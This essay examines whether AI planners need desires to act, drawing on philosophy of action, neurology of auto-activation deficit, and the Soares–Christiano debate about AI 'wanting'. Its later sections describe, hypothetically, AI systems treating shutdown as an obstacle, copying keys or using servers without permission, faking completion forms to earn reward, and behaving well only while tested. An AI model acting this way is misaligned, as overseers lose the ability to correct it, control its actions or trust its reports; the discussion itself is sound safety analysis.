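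A model can contain a plan without following it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that many models have information at a line break that could serve as a plan for the text to come, but their output depends on the last word. This was true of every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama 3 model up to 70 billion. Finding a plan with a probe, a tool that reads information from a network's internal activity, therefore doesn't establish that the plan controls the output.

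These studies are about what a model is going to write, whereas the argument from inner actions is about how it chooses what to compute. A standard language model runs through the same layers for each word, so much of its control over its thinking comes from choosing how long to reason, what to write down and which tools to call. Researchers can observe those choices more easily than a hidden plan.

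Researchers could test the fourth claim by training a model only on internal choices, such as how long to reason and which stored documents to open. They would then put a useful server within the model's reach, without permission to use it, and compare the model with an equally capable one that hadn't had the training. If the trained model took the server more often, the habit would have carried over. Researchers could also find and suppress the internal state that makes a model open documents. If the model stopped opening documents but still took servers, the two habits would have separate causes, and the argument would fail for that model, though the model could still be dangerous for other reasons.

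## Whether action needs a desire as well as a plan

People often work out how to do something and then don't do it. Someone can know exactly how to get a parcel into a locked office by noon and still not deliver it. The usual explanation is that they didn't want to enough. If people have to want something before they act, perhaps a planner that wants nothing will never act, however good its plans are. Whether that follows depends on how far reasoning alone can take someone towards acting, and on what "want" means for a machine.

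### Where practical reasoning ends

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Aristotle is usually read as holding that it concludes in an action, whereas an ordinary syllogism concludes in a belief. In a practical syllogism, one premise states something worth doing and another identifies a case of it. Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, quotes Aristotle's example of a man who thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and "straightaway" walks.

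Tenenbaum defends this view. John Broome thinks practical reasoning ends one step earlier, in an intention to walk. Joseph Raz and Robert Audi think it ends earlier still, in a belief about what the person has reason to do. Brunero points out in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* that they disagree about where reasoning properly finishes, which isn't always where it stops, since someone who dies halfway through an argument stops without reaching a conclusion.

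In Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, a person intends to go to a conference and learns that they can't attend without registering in advance. The intention and the belief together lead them to intend to register. Broome says that someone reasoning this way has to keep track of the type of each attitude as well as its content. "I shall attend the conference" can express either an intention or a prediction, and the two lead to different conclusions. The steps of the parcel plan are ambiguous in the same way. "The porter's phone will ring at ten" could be a forecast or a step that a system is about to carry out.

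The standard objection to Aristotle's view is a case of sudden paralysis. A woman decides to turn on the light because it's getting too dark to read. She intends to flip the switch, but her arm has stopped working. Her reasoning is correct and complete, yet she doesn't act. Brunero quotes Broome's conclusion: "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us." Aristotle seems to have known about such cases, since he says elsewhere that the person must act if they are able to and nothing prevents them.

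Tenenbaum discusses a similar case. At 11:45 Larry decides to ring a restaurant at noon, and at 11:55 he dies. Tenenbaum argues that Larry never reached an unconditional conclusion, even though he seems to have finished reasoning and lost only the chance to act, because an intention always leaves something open. Suppose a computer blocks the straight path to a light switch. Someone who intends to turn on the light could carry out that intention by shoving the computer to the floor, but this would be irrational if they cared more about the computer than the light. Adding "go round the computer" to the intention doesn't solve the problem, because they might notice broken glass on the way. An intention describes only a kind of action, and any of the action's endless details could matter. Tenenbaum concludes that the reasoning continues until the action is complete.

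Paul (2013), in *The conclusion of practical reasoning*, defends the opposite view, that reasoning ends in an attitude towards a type of action. She explained her reasons in an interview with Marshall, *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*. The reasons for signing a contract don't favour any one of the six pens on the table, so the signer just picks one. She also imagines three people who each decide to bomb an enemy target. One doesn't foresee that civilians will die, another foresees it and regrets it, and the third wants it to happen. All three perform the same type of action, so Paul argues that the difference between them must lie in a state of mind distinct from the action.

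The examples of the pens and the computer are compatible. Some details don't matter, and a person may have to keep thinking about the ones that do while crossing the room. But it doesn't follow that the last step of this thinking is the movement itself. The parcel system that checks the records after every phone call also keeps choosing as it acts, and each choice is still separate from the call that follows it.

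Weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement about what one should do, is a problem for Broome's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. Raz says it would be odd to ask this person when they are going to finish their reasoning. They have finished it but lack resolve. If paralysis shows that reasoning stops short of action, weakness of will seems to show that it stops short of intention too.

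Brunero answers that this depends on where the reasoning starts. He agrees that going from "I should work on my paper" to an intention to work may not be reasoning. But the person who intends to attend the conference starts with an intention, and if a phone call distracts them before they form the intention to register, they have left their reasoning unfinished. He therefore allows practical reasoning to end in either a belief or an intention. This handles both cases well, since neither the paralysed reader, who reached an intention, nor the novel reader, who reached a belief, reasoned badly.

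None of these accounts predicts that a planner will act. On Broome's and Raz's views, a planner can reason perfectly and still not act. Aristotle's view appears to connect reasoning and action more closely, but only by restricting what counts as practical. According to Brunero, defenders of Aristotle's view classify reasoning that doesn't lead to an action as theoretical reasoning about a practical subject. By that standard, the system that prints the steps for the parcel is reasoning theoretically.

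### The Humean theory of motivation

David Hume wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The modern theory named after him holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. On this view, someone who believes the front desk can find the porter will ring the desk only if they also want something the porter can provide.

The best-known argument for the theory uses the idea of "direction of fit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sketch of a finished building with an architect's blueprint. If the building doesn't match the sketch, the sketch is wrong. If it doesn't match the blueprint, the builders should change the building. A belief is like the sketch, and a desire or an intention is like the blueprint. Michael Smith made this idea central to the debate in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). In outline, the argument is:

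1. To act for an end, a person must be in a state whose function is to make the world match it.
2. The function of a belief is to match the world.
3. No single state can have both functions.
4. A state whose function is to make the world match it is a desire.
5. So nobody acts for an end without a desire.

Critics have attacked the third premise by proposing states that are both beliefs and desires, which some philosophers call "besires". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that such states need not be incoherent, because the two functions can concern different things. For example, the belief that racism is wrong should match the moral facts, while the desire that comes with it is for less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. If that is right, the case against besires is mainly that they explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires can't.

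Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that every action needs a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental states. The second is that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire they already have. He limits both claims to human beings and says he doesn't think the theory is true of every possible agent.

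He also says that people are more motivated to do something if they have a stronger desire for the result, or think the action is more likely to achieve it. If there is one action that they are most motivated to do, they start doing it. (He says "initiate" rather than "perform" so that the theory covers someone who tries to push a button without knowing that they are paralysed.) The first claim resembles a planner's scoring rule, which also favours actions that are likely to lead to good results. The second resembles Karnofsky's instruction to execute the best action. According to Sinhababu, desire both ranks actions and starts one in people, but a designer can give a planner the scoring rule without the instruction.

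The main anti-Humean reply is that beliefs can create new desires. The philosopher Stephen Darwall invented Roberta, a student from a comfortable small town who sees a film about the plight of textile workers in the southern United States. She comes to believe she has a duty to help and starts volunteering a few hours a week to promote a boycott. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that her belief could have produced a desire to help that didn't serve any earlier desire. Sinhababu replies that Roberta must already have wanted other people not to suffer, and takes her shock at the film as evidence. May objects that this adds a desire to the story. People often explain an action by saying that someone thought it was right, and he thinks anyone who insists on an earlier desire has to show that it existed.

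Everyday explanations are weak evidence for this, because they leave out what everyone takes for granted. "She took an umbrella because it was raining" doesn't mention that she wanted to stay dry. Sinhababu's evidence is somewhat better, since his theory predicts that people will be upset when they learn something they desire is not the case. But Roberta could also be upset because she has just started to believe that something terrible is happening.

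Even if May is right, people don't act without desires. He accepts that anyone who does something intentionally has a desire to do it, in the broad sense of a state whose function is to bring something about. He disputes only whether that desire must arise from an earlier one.

For a planner, this is a question about where new goals could come from. Suppose the parcel system had a rule that took any conclusion of the form "it would be best if this happened" and saved it as a goal. It could then pursue ends that nobody gave it and that served none of its earlier goals. A Humean might call the rule itself a desire. May warns against stretching the word "desire" to cover a mere tendency to move from one state to another, and that seems right here, because the rule isn't directed at any particular result. Planning doesn't require such a rule, so a developer or a training process would have to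 supply it.

### Bratman's view of intention

Someone can want to do something without having decided to do it. Michael Bratman argues that a decision produces an intention, and that an intention is a separate state of mind rather than a combination of desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he points out that people sometimes have to choose between equally attractive options. Suppose a traveller likes two trains equally and picks the earlier one. Her desire to catch it is no stronger than before, but she now works out how to reach the station by seven and stops thinking about the later train.

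The same problem arose for the parcel planner, which had 45 equally good sequences. A system that tried to follow two of them at once might book two couriers.

Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he doesn't have time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, since he knows he couldn't carry out a plan that included both. Wanting both would still be rational however strong the desires were, so an intention can't just be a very strong desire.

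Bratman tests the idea with a pair of video games. A player uses one hand for each game and tries to hit a target in both. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, but he thinks that trying for both gives him the best chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, and Bratman says that he does so intentionally. If that required intending to hit the first target, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard at both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew couldn't both succeed. But his strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that he was aiming at each target without intending, or planning, to hit either one in particular.

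People tend to keep an intention once they have formed it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman says that this is often a matter of habit, and that it suits creatures with limited time to think. People can also intend to do something without being confident that they will succeed. Paul gives the example of someone who intends to quit smoking but doubts that they will manage it. The doubt is consistent with the intention, as long as the person at least tries to quit.

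Bratman also notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, perhaps one that assigns actions to circumstances, or the state of a person who has adopted such a structure. A planner's output is a plan only in the abstract sense. The parcel system can print one plan with a courier at eleven and another with a courier at half past eleven without being inconsistent, because it has adopted neither.

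Software can imitate much of what adopting a plan involves, and belief-desire-intention programs were designed to do so. If a system books a courier for half past eleven and from then on considers only ways of getting the door open by that time, it is treating the booking as settled. It may not be committed in Bratman's sense, since he describes standards that a person can be criticised for failing to meet, but that does not affect whether the courier comes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability, uses Bratman's theory but denies that current AI systems have commitments of this kind, saying that they only behave as though they shared a plan with their users.

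### Two senses of "desire"

The argument that a planner won't act because it has no desires can be put like this:

1. Nothing acts unless it has a desire.
2. A planner has no desires.
3. So a planner won't act.

This argument works only if "desire" means the same thing in both premises. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* says philosophers often use the word as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a simple theory of this sort, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The first premise is then true almost by definition, but the second is false of a planner that has a phone line and a clock and is set up to deliver any parcel it finds. That planner has a desire in this sense simply because of how someone connected its parts.

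In everyday speech, desire usually also involves feelings. Someone who wants tea enjoys the thought of it and is bothered by not having any. If "desire" means this, the second premise may well be true of the parcel system, but there is little reason to believe the first. Evidence that people need feelings in order to act isn't evidence that a machine does. Feelings may not be enough to produce action either. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that creatures could take pleasure in things but have no disposition to do anything about them.

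Humeans have faced the same charge. Critics say their theory is true only if "desire" means any state that can cause action, which makes the theory uninteresting. Sinhababu responds by listing other effects of desire. It directs people's attention, makes them pleased when success looks more likely, and grows stronger when they vividly imagine what they want. He argues that these effects explain how people feel when they are deciding what to do. This is a good defence of the theory for human beings, because the effects give it predictions that could turn out to be false. But it doesn't help the argument about planners, because a system could make phone calls without any of these other effects.

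May discusses a man, based on an example of Warren Quinn's, who turns on any radio that he believes is off. He doesn't like music or mind silence, and he sees nothing good about having the radio on. We could reasonably deny that he wants the radios on in any ordinary sense, but we should still expect him to turn them on.

The simple theory of desire probably counts too much. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act in a way that makes her stutter, but she doesn't desire to. Philosophers therefore often add that the person must be disposed to do whatever they believe will bring the result about, which is closer to behavioural wanting. Even this has odd consequences. Dennis Stampe points out that a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will be a double fault may become more likely to serve that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival theories,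 and they give different answers about the parcel system that runs continuously:

| What it takes to desire a delivery | Does the continuous parcel system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes, if its predictions count as beliefs |
| Being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to happen | Only if the system can feel pleasure |
| Believing that it is good | Only if giving it a high score counts as believing this |
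| Having one's attention keep returning to reasons for it | Perhaps, since it checks for parcels every minute |
| Using representations of it to drive learning from rewards | Only if it goes on learning from its deliveries |

These answers about which systems have desires don't match which systems act. The system that only prints plans uses the same scoring rule as the continuous one, so if a high score is enough for a desire, both have one. The learning theory allows a creature to have desires even if it can't move or feel anything. On that theory, a plan-only system still being trained with rewards might have desires but no way to act on them, while a finished system that had stopped learning could act without having any.

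A better version of the argument relies on direction of fit, not feelings. A planner's model of the building works like a set of beliefs, and making it more accurate won't cause a phone call. Something else has to respond to an undelivered parcel by getting the parcel moved. A system that only plans lacks this part, so it won't act.

I think this argument is sound, but it covers much less than the original one.

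It applies to systems without the extra part. We can tell whether a planner has that part only by looking at what happens to its plans. Calling the part a desire adds nothing to the channel, trigger and execution loop already listed.

The ambiguity can also mislead people in the other direction. The continuous parcel system has a desire in the technical sense, but that doesn't mean it will be disappointed when a parcel goes missing or start to want other things.

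### People who don't start by themselves

Some people with brain damage can still think and move, but rarely do anything unless someone prompts them. The damage affects the basal ganglia, groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement and motivation. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit. A patient may sit idle for hours, then perform well when someone sets a task.

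Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues, in *Obsessive compulsive behavioural changes bilateral basal ganglia lesions*, described eight patients with damage on both sides of the brain. The patients' main symptoms were inertia and a loss of drive, but their intellect was intact. They had mild movement problems or none, so physical weakness doesn't explain their inactivity.

The loss of self-starting wasn't complete. Some patients had compulsive routines, a few very elaborate, so a person who did little else unprompted might still carry out a ritual. The damage may have affected more than one function. Scans of seven patients showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, and two of the eight had general shrinkage of the brain.

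*Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes auto-activation deficit from a kind of apathy in which people struggle to work out a plan. The planning problem may come from damage to the outer part of the prefrontal cortex and the connected regions of the basal ganglia. Auto-activation deficit usually follows damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus, which carries signals out of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. This suggests that planning and self-starting depend on partly different circuits in people.

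Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues (2008) suspected that these patients have trouble turning an expected reward into activity. *Disconnecting force from money* compared two hand-grip tasks. In one, people followed instructions on how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. Because both tasks used the same muscles, the comparison could separate the ability to produce force from the effect of a reward on it. The main result was that the damage disconnected force from money.

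*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar finding in one patient who became profoundly apathetic after small areas of damage on both sides of the brain. The study used eye-movement tests instead of a hand grip. The patient was insensitive to rewards, and treatment that acted on dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another, reversed this. The case is so rare that it is hard to know how far the result applies to other patients.

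Grip force is only an indirect measure of self-starting. Both of Schmidt and colleagues' tasks began with an experimenter asking someone to take part, and how hard a person squeezes is separate from whether they begin. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* found that activity in the brain's reward system was related to people's peak force when money was at stake, but not to how they began the movement. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* also raises the possibility that separate circuits control force and initiation, though it calls this speculative. A patient whose grip doesn't respond to money may therefore have a problem with effort, and the experiment can't show how much of their idleness this explains.

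*Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) reports that some of these patients say they have no thoughts at all when nobody is prompting them, so they may not have finished plans waiting for a signal to begin. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare this difficulty in starting a thought with the freezing that people with Parkinson's disease can experience when they try to walk. The patients who report no unprompted thoughts are more like the parcel system that computes nothing until a request arrives than the one that prints its steps and stops.

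The evidence from these patients only partly supports the Humean theory. It shows that people need more than an intact intellect to act. But the damage could have removed a desire, or cut the connection between a desire and the movement that would satisfy it. In the second case, a patient might want the money as much as anyone and still not squeeze harder.

The condition also shows that something can think well when asked and still not start things by itself. It doesn't show what a machine would need in order to start. A timer can start a parcel system, for example, without anything like a reward system. Nor does it show that planning and starting will be separate in an AI system that learned both through training. A developer can find and delete the timer in the parcel system, but in a trained network the same connections might do both jobs, and scans of human brains won't show which ones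 to remove.

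## Wanting as persistence toward a target

Behavioural wanting is only a pattern of persistence toward a target, whatever causes it. The continuous parcel system shows this pattern because it keeps getting parcels delivered when something goes wrong. When the porter is away, it rings security, and when the lift breaks, it finds a courier who will take the stairs. Philosophers disagree about whether the system has a desire, but the porter can see that the parcels keep arriving without having a theory about it.

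Nate Soares uses "want" in this sense in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a November 2023 post. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. Models at the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares claimed that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact, and that an AI that became good at long tasks would also come to want things.

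### Coming back after each obstacle

Soares argues that anyone working on a long task will meet obstacles they didn't plan for, because the world is large and surprising. A system that turns to something else after an obstacle won't finish, so he concludes that one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its target. He means only this persistence when he says the system "wants" the target.

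Some invented numbers show why length matters. Suppose a system can solve every problem it meets, but returns to its target after an obstacle only 95% of the time. It gets past five obstacles in 77% of attempts, but past fifty in only 8%. If it returns 99% of the time, it gets past fifty in about 60%.

Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of persistence comes in degrees, and Soares grants that chess programs already have some of it, since they steer the board towards checkmate however the opponent moves.

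Repeating a step differs from returning to a target. *The Road to Wanting*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 to accompany a book, describes a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for problems. While she was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he repeated this forty times with the same result. A wasp in another colony stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The second wasp seems more purposeful, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes. A parcel system that calls the same unanswered phone all morning is repeating a step, as the first wasp did.

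Soares says his claim feels almost tautological, which makes it hard to deny but limits what follows from it. If wanting is persistence, a system that persists through a long task wants to finish that task. The definition doesn't determine what the system will do when the task is over or someone withdraws it.

Soares's conclusion about danger also relies on the claim that an AI's target need not be what developers trained for or what a user requested. Like Yudkowsky, he compares AI training to natural selection, which gave people a taste for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these led to plenty of descendants until people invented birth control. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, Yudkowsky and Soares later give the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The barn would look the same whether the AI liked bright colours, the owner's approving looks,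 or many things at once.

Soares writes that if such a system has become very good at getting past obstacles, a person who tries to shut it down is one more obstacle. This depends on the system having a target that outlasts the request. Soares says he offers even less argument for his claim about targets than for his claim about persistence.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, disagreed in the comments. Suppose a system reliably picks the best action when people ask it how to get as much X as possible. Christiano thought it unclear that the system wants X. He asked what would happen if the question were about Y instead. The system might want the same thing as before, or it might just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

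Someone could ask the parcel planner, on the same morning, how to get the parcel into the office by noon and how to keep it out until noon. For the first request, it finds a way round the absent porter. For the second, it suggests that the front desk hold the parcel, and it offers an alternative if the desk refuses. It plans around obstacles equally well in both cases, but it can hardly want both outcomes.

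Christiano pointed out that language-model agents already worked around obstacles to whatever task people gave them. By Soares's definition, those agents wanted things, so it was odd for him to say that current AI showed little sign of wanting. Christiano suspected that the meaning of "want" shifted partway through the argument. In one sense, any system used for a long task wants to complete it. In another, a system that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that get in its way. Showing that an AI wants something in the first sense doesn't show that it will resist anyone.

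He did expect more capable systems to want things. He wrote that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. He thought this claim was much closer to a tautology than Soares's, and that it had little to do with task length.

One commenter defended Soares by citing Soares's earlier point that a plan for an unpredictable task is too big to write out in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered that people could ask for the best next action each time something changes. He imagined training an AI to work towards an objective over six months while a person rates each hour of its work by how useful it looks. The AI might learn to take actions that the rater expects to be useful, without aiming at the result six months away. Greenblatt accepted that this might greatly reduce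 performance, but thought it unclear by how much.

He added that corporations often achieve long-run goals this way. Someone objected that corporations do involve wanting, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but an employee who wants a good review this quarter doesn't need to want what the company will achieve in ten years.

Another commenter wrote that he could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A critic replied that this changes the question. The example shows that someone can plan for an end they don't want, which Soares accepts, but it leaves open whether anything can plan without wanting anything at all. The commenter presumably answers because he wants to help or to win the argument.

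A machine may be able to plan without wanting anything, even in the sense of persisting toward a target. One participant said that a system that can explain how to solve a problem won't necessarily solve a problem that gets in the way of explaining. The parcel planner may be able to list six ways past a locked door, yet do nothing when its own printer jams. If it looked for another printer, that would be some evidence that it wanted to deliver its answer.

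### A bet about novels

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong. He himself predicted that AIs would manage long tasks, including writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over from one situation to another. He expected most of their agency to come from software that prompts the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and summarise the results.

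Turner gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He gave an 85% chance that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it.

Nobody agreed on how to measure how "tool-like" a system was. One commenter said this was almost the whole disagreement, and that a good measure was many scientific insights away. Turner suggested polling alignment researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. Without such a measure, even an AI that wrote bestselling novels wouldn't settle the disagreement.

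Novels are also an easy case for Turner's side, though Soares chose the example himself. Christiano noted that a writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and then add the hints. A manuscript doesn't change unless the writer changes it, so writing one involves few of the surprises that Soares's argument depends on.

### Wanting what the prompt asks for

In reply to Christiano and Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. He preferred to establish first that systems able to do long tasks also want things, and then to argue about whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want. He agreed with Greenblatt that this control could weaken if reinforcement learning became a bigger part of training.

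Defining wanting as persistence toward a target removes much of the disagreement. When someone suggested it would be clearer to show people language-model agents pursuing goals and warn that such agents would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours, Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly what he already told people. But Soares had said it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting more. If pursuing a goal set by the prompt counts as wanting, Soares's claim is easy to defend, but it is no longer an argument against people who are reassured by how easily today's models can be redirected.

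Steven Byrnes, a researcher who later reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual selection of its best work, thought its main insight was that one observation can sound like good or bad news. People worried about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves, while investors who hope for an AI that can found and run a company are disappointed by this and are paying people to change it.

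Byrnes found this important but obvious, and voted against including the post. He complained that it didn't mention the known ways to avoid the problem. An AI could want to finish a task and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could override the first when they conflict. Developers might design the first want so that it doesn't make betraying them look attractive in new situations, although he was sceptical about doing this in practice. Or people could stay involved in long tasks instead of building AIs that complete them alone.

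### Changing the request

Both sides expect a capable system to work around the porter's absence, so watching it do that can't settle who is right. A better test is to change the request and see whether the system's target changes too.

Suppose someone asks a system to get a parcel into the office, and the system gets past two or three obstacles. The person then asks it to take the parcel to the loading bay, or tells it to leave the parcel alone. The last column of the table adds a delivery form that the system could fill in falsely.

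| What the system pursues | New request: loading bay | Request withdrawn | It could fake the delivery form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the current request asks for | Takes the parcel to the bay | Stops | Makes the delivery |
| Parcels in that office | Takes the parcel to the office | Carries on | Makes the delivery to the office |
| Good marks on the form | Takes the parcel to the bay if the form asks for that | Stops if the form rewards stopping | Fills in the form |

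Christiano's system that answers equally well for any X belongs in the first row. Soares's warning about shutdown concerns systems like the one in the second. The third is close to what Christiano expects from training on rewards. Changing the request may not reveal it, because the system's visible target changes with the request while its real target is still good marks. Testers would have to find a case where doing what someone asked differs from doing what earns good marks.

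Testers should also change the request at different times, including partway through a task. A single-minded program of the kind Rao and Georgeff describe would accept any target at the start but would not drop it halfway. A system that passes when each request arrives in a new conversation could still fail when someone interrupts it with a different request.

A system can have a mixture of targets. If it makes whatever delivery someone asks for but also has a key copied every time, the deliveries pass the test, but the key copying fails because it happens regardless of the request. Testers therefore need to look for behavior that stays the same across very different requests. This is harder than checking one delivery, especially if the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over.

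The result also depends on where testers draw the boundary of the system. The language model inside the continuous parcel system may switch targets as soon as its prompt changes, while the software around it sends the same saved goal every minute. If the office manager's message goes to an inbox that nothing reads, the whole system fails the test even though the model passes, and the effect on the porter is the same whichever part is responsible.

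### How rewarding results can teach persistence

Outcome-based training rewards a system for the result it achieves, not for each step it takes. Suppose every training run begins with a request to deliver a parcel. The model writes a plan and then stops 90% of the time. In the other 10% it continues, by making the calls itself, and half of those attempts succeed. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is

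$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05.$$

A common training method makes a choice more likely if it leads to more than the average reward, and less likely if it leads to less. The two choices compare with the average as follows:

$$\text{continuing: } 0.5 - 0.05 = +0.45, \qquad \text{stopping: } 0 - 0.05 = -0.05.$$

Training therefore reinforces continuing and discourages stopping. A failed attempt is also slightly discouraged, at −0.05, but a successful one gets +0.95, so continuing averages +0.45. Once the model continues in half of its runs, the average reward has risen to 0.25, so continuing averages +0.25 and stopping gets −0.25. The model ends up carrying out nearly every plan, although nobody wrote Karnofsky's second instruction, to execute the action.

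If the model had never continued, every run would have earned 0 and the method would have had nothing to reinforce. The first few attempts to continue have to come from somewhere else, such as examples of people finishing their work.

The same arithmetic applies when something goes wrong. If the porter doesn't answer, giving up earns no reward, while ringing security sometimes leads to a delivery, so training reinforces the call. A model that meets thousands of different obstacles may learn a general habit of looking for another way, because that works in more situations than separate rules for each obstacle would. Such training is a plausible source of the persistence in Soares's argument.

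But all these runs started with a request. A model that had learned "finish what someone asks for" would earn the same reward as one that had learned "deal with anything left undone", because the training never included an undelivered parcel that nobody had mentioned. The technology researcher Eric Drexler similarly argues in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that training a system to win games doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

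To start deliveries without being asked, the model would have to respond to a line in the mailroom's records the way it had learned to respond to a request. Something would also have to run the model when nobody was asking for anything, and give it the records and a phone. To pursue the same goal for weeks, it would need either a memory of the goal or a tendency to arrive at it again each time. Training on requested deliveries might produce that response to records and that tendency as side effects, but it doesn't reward either.

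Developers can influence which rule the model learns. They could add training runs in which the records show an undelivered parcel but nobody has made a request, and deduct a point if the model books a courier. A model that deals with anything left undone would then score worse. They could also directly teach the model to start tasks unasked by rewarding it for noticing and fixing problems, as a company might want from an office assistant.

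Unrequested steps are easier to learn when they are part of a requested task. Suppose copying the office key raises the chance of a successful delivery from 50% to 60%. If the reward is 1 for a successful delivery and 0 otherwise, runs with a copied key receive 0.10 more reward on average, so training reinforces copying the key. If the key would help only with next week's parcels and each run ends before then, copying it adds no reward.

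### Whether effective AIs become driven

Yudkowsky and Soares made a broader version of the argument in 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. They again define wanting by behaviour, and in *Resources for Chapter 3* they leave open whether an AI will have anything like human feelings. In *Aren't AIs just tools?* they conclude, "As AIs are trained to be more effective, they tend to get more driven".

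*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* asks whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting past roadblocks, working out what it needs to know, and running its own experiments. It answers "possibly", since a few simple drug discoveries might be enough. It says that curing cancer is more likely to need a driven AI, and that curing ageing almost certainly would. Companies will keep training AIs for harder problems, which on this view will keep making them more driven. Drives can help even when they are aimed at slightly the wrong thing, as a taste for hot meals helped people have descendants.

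They also doubt that developers can make an AI effective without the drive. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they note that some AIs acted a bit lazy and that the companies retrained them to push harder. They suspect that laziness in people often reflects a lack of good options, since many people who seem lazy will compete hard for resources in a board game.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejected the whole approach in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book. He wrote that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand a complicated program isn't evidence that it has desires. He attributed an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to its training. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the behaviour comes from training. A model that has learned to keep trying until a courier comes will get one, whether or not anyone calls this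 a desire. Readers of the post asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything other than computation.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. He says that today's systems will sit there forever if nobody asks them anything. This is true of a model with no trigger, but a timer would start it running without changing the model. We can therefore infer little from its idleness about which targets it would pursue once it was running.

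Drexler better explains why AI might differ from animals. Evolution removed organisms that failed to keep themselves alive, so everything an animal can do evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a model to perform tasks, and doesn't normally reward it for continuing to exist. Drexler thinks this is more like breeding dogs or cattle, and that it produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He accepts that models learn from human writing and so can also behave like people who want to survive or gain power, but he expects this behavior to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's drives.

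He argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some designs won't. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that capable AIs must become driven. But Yudkowsky and Soares say here that AIs "tend to" become driven. They are predicting how the systems that companies train will turn out, so a safe design that nobody uses wouldn't refute them. They also don't need to assume a built-in survival drive, because a system whose target outlasts the request it was given has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't reach the target afterwards.

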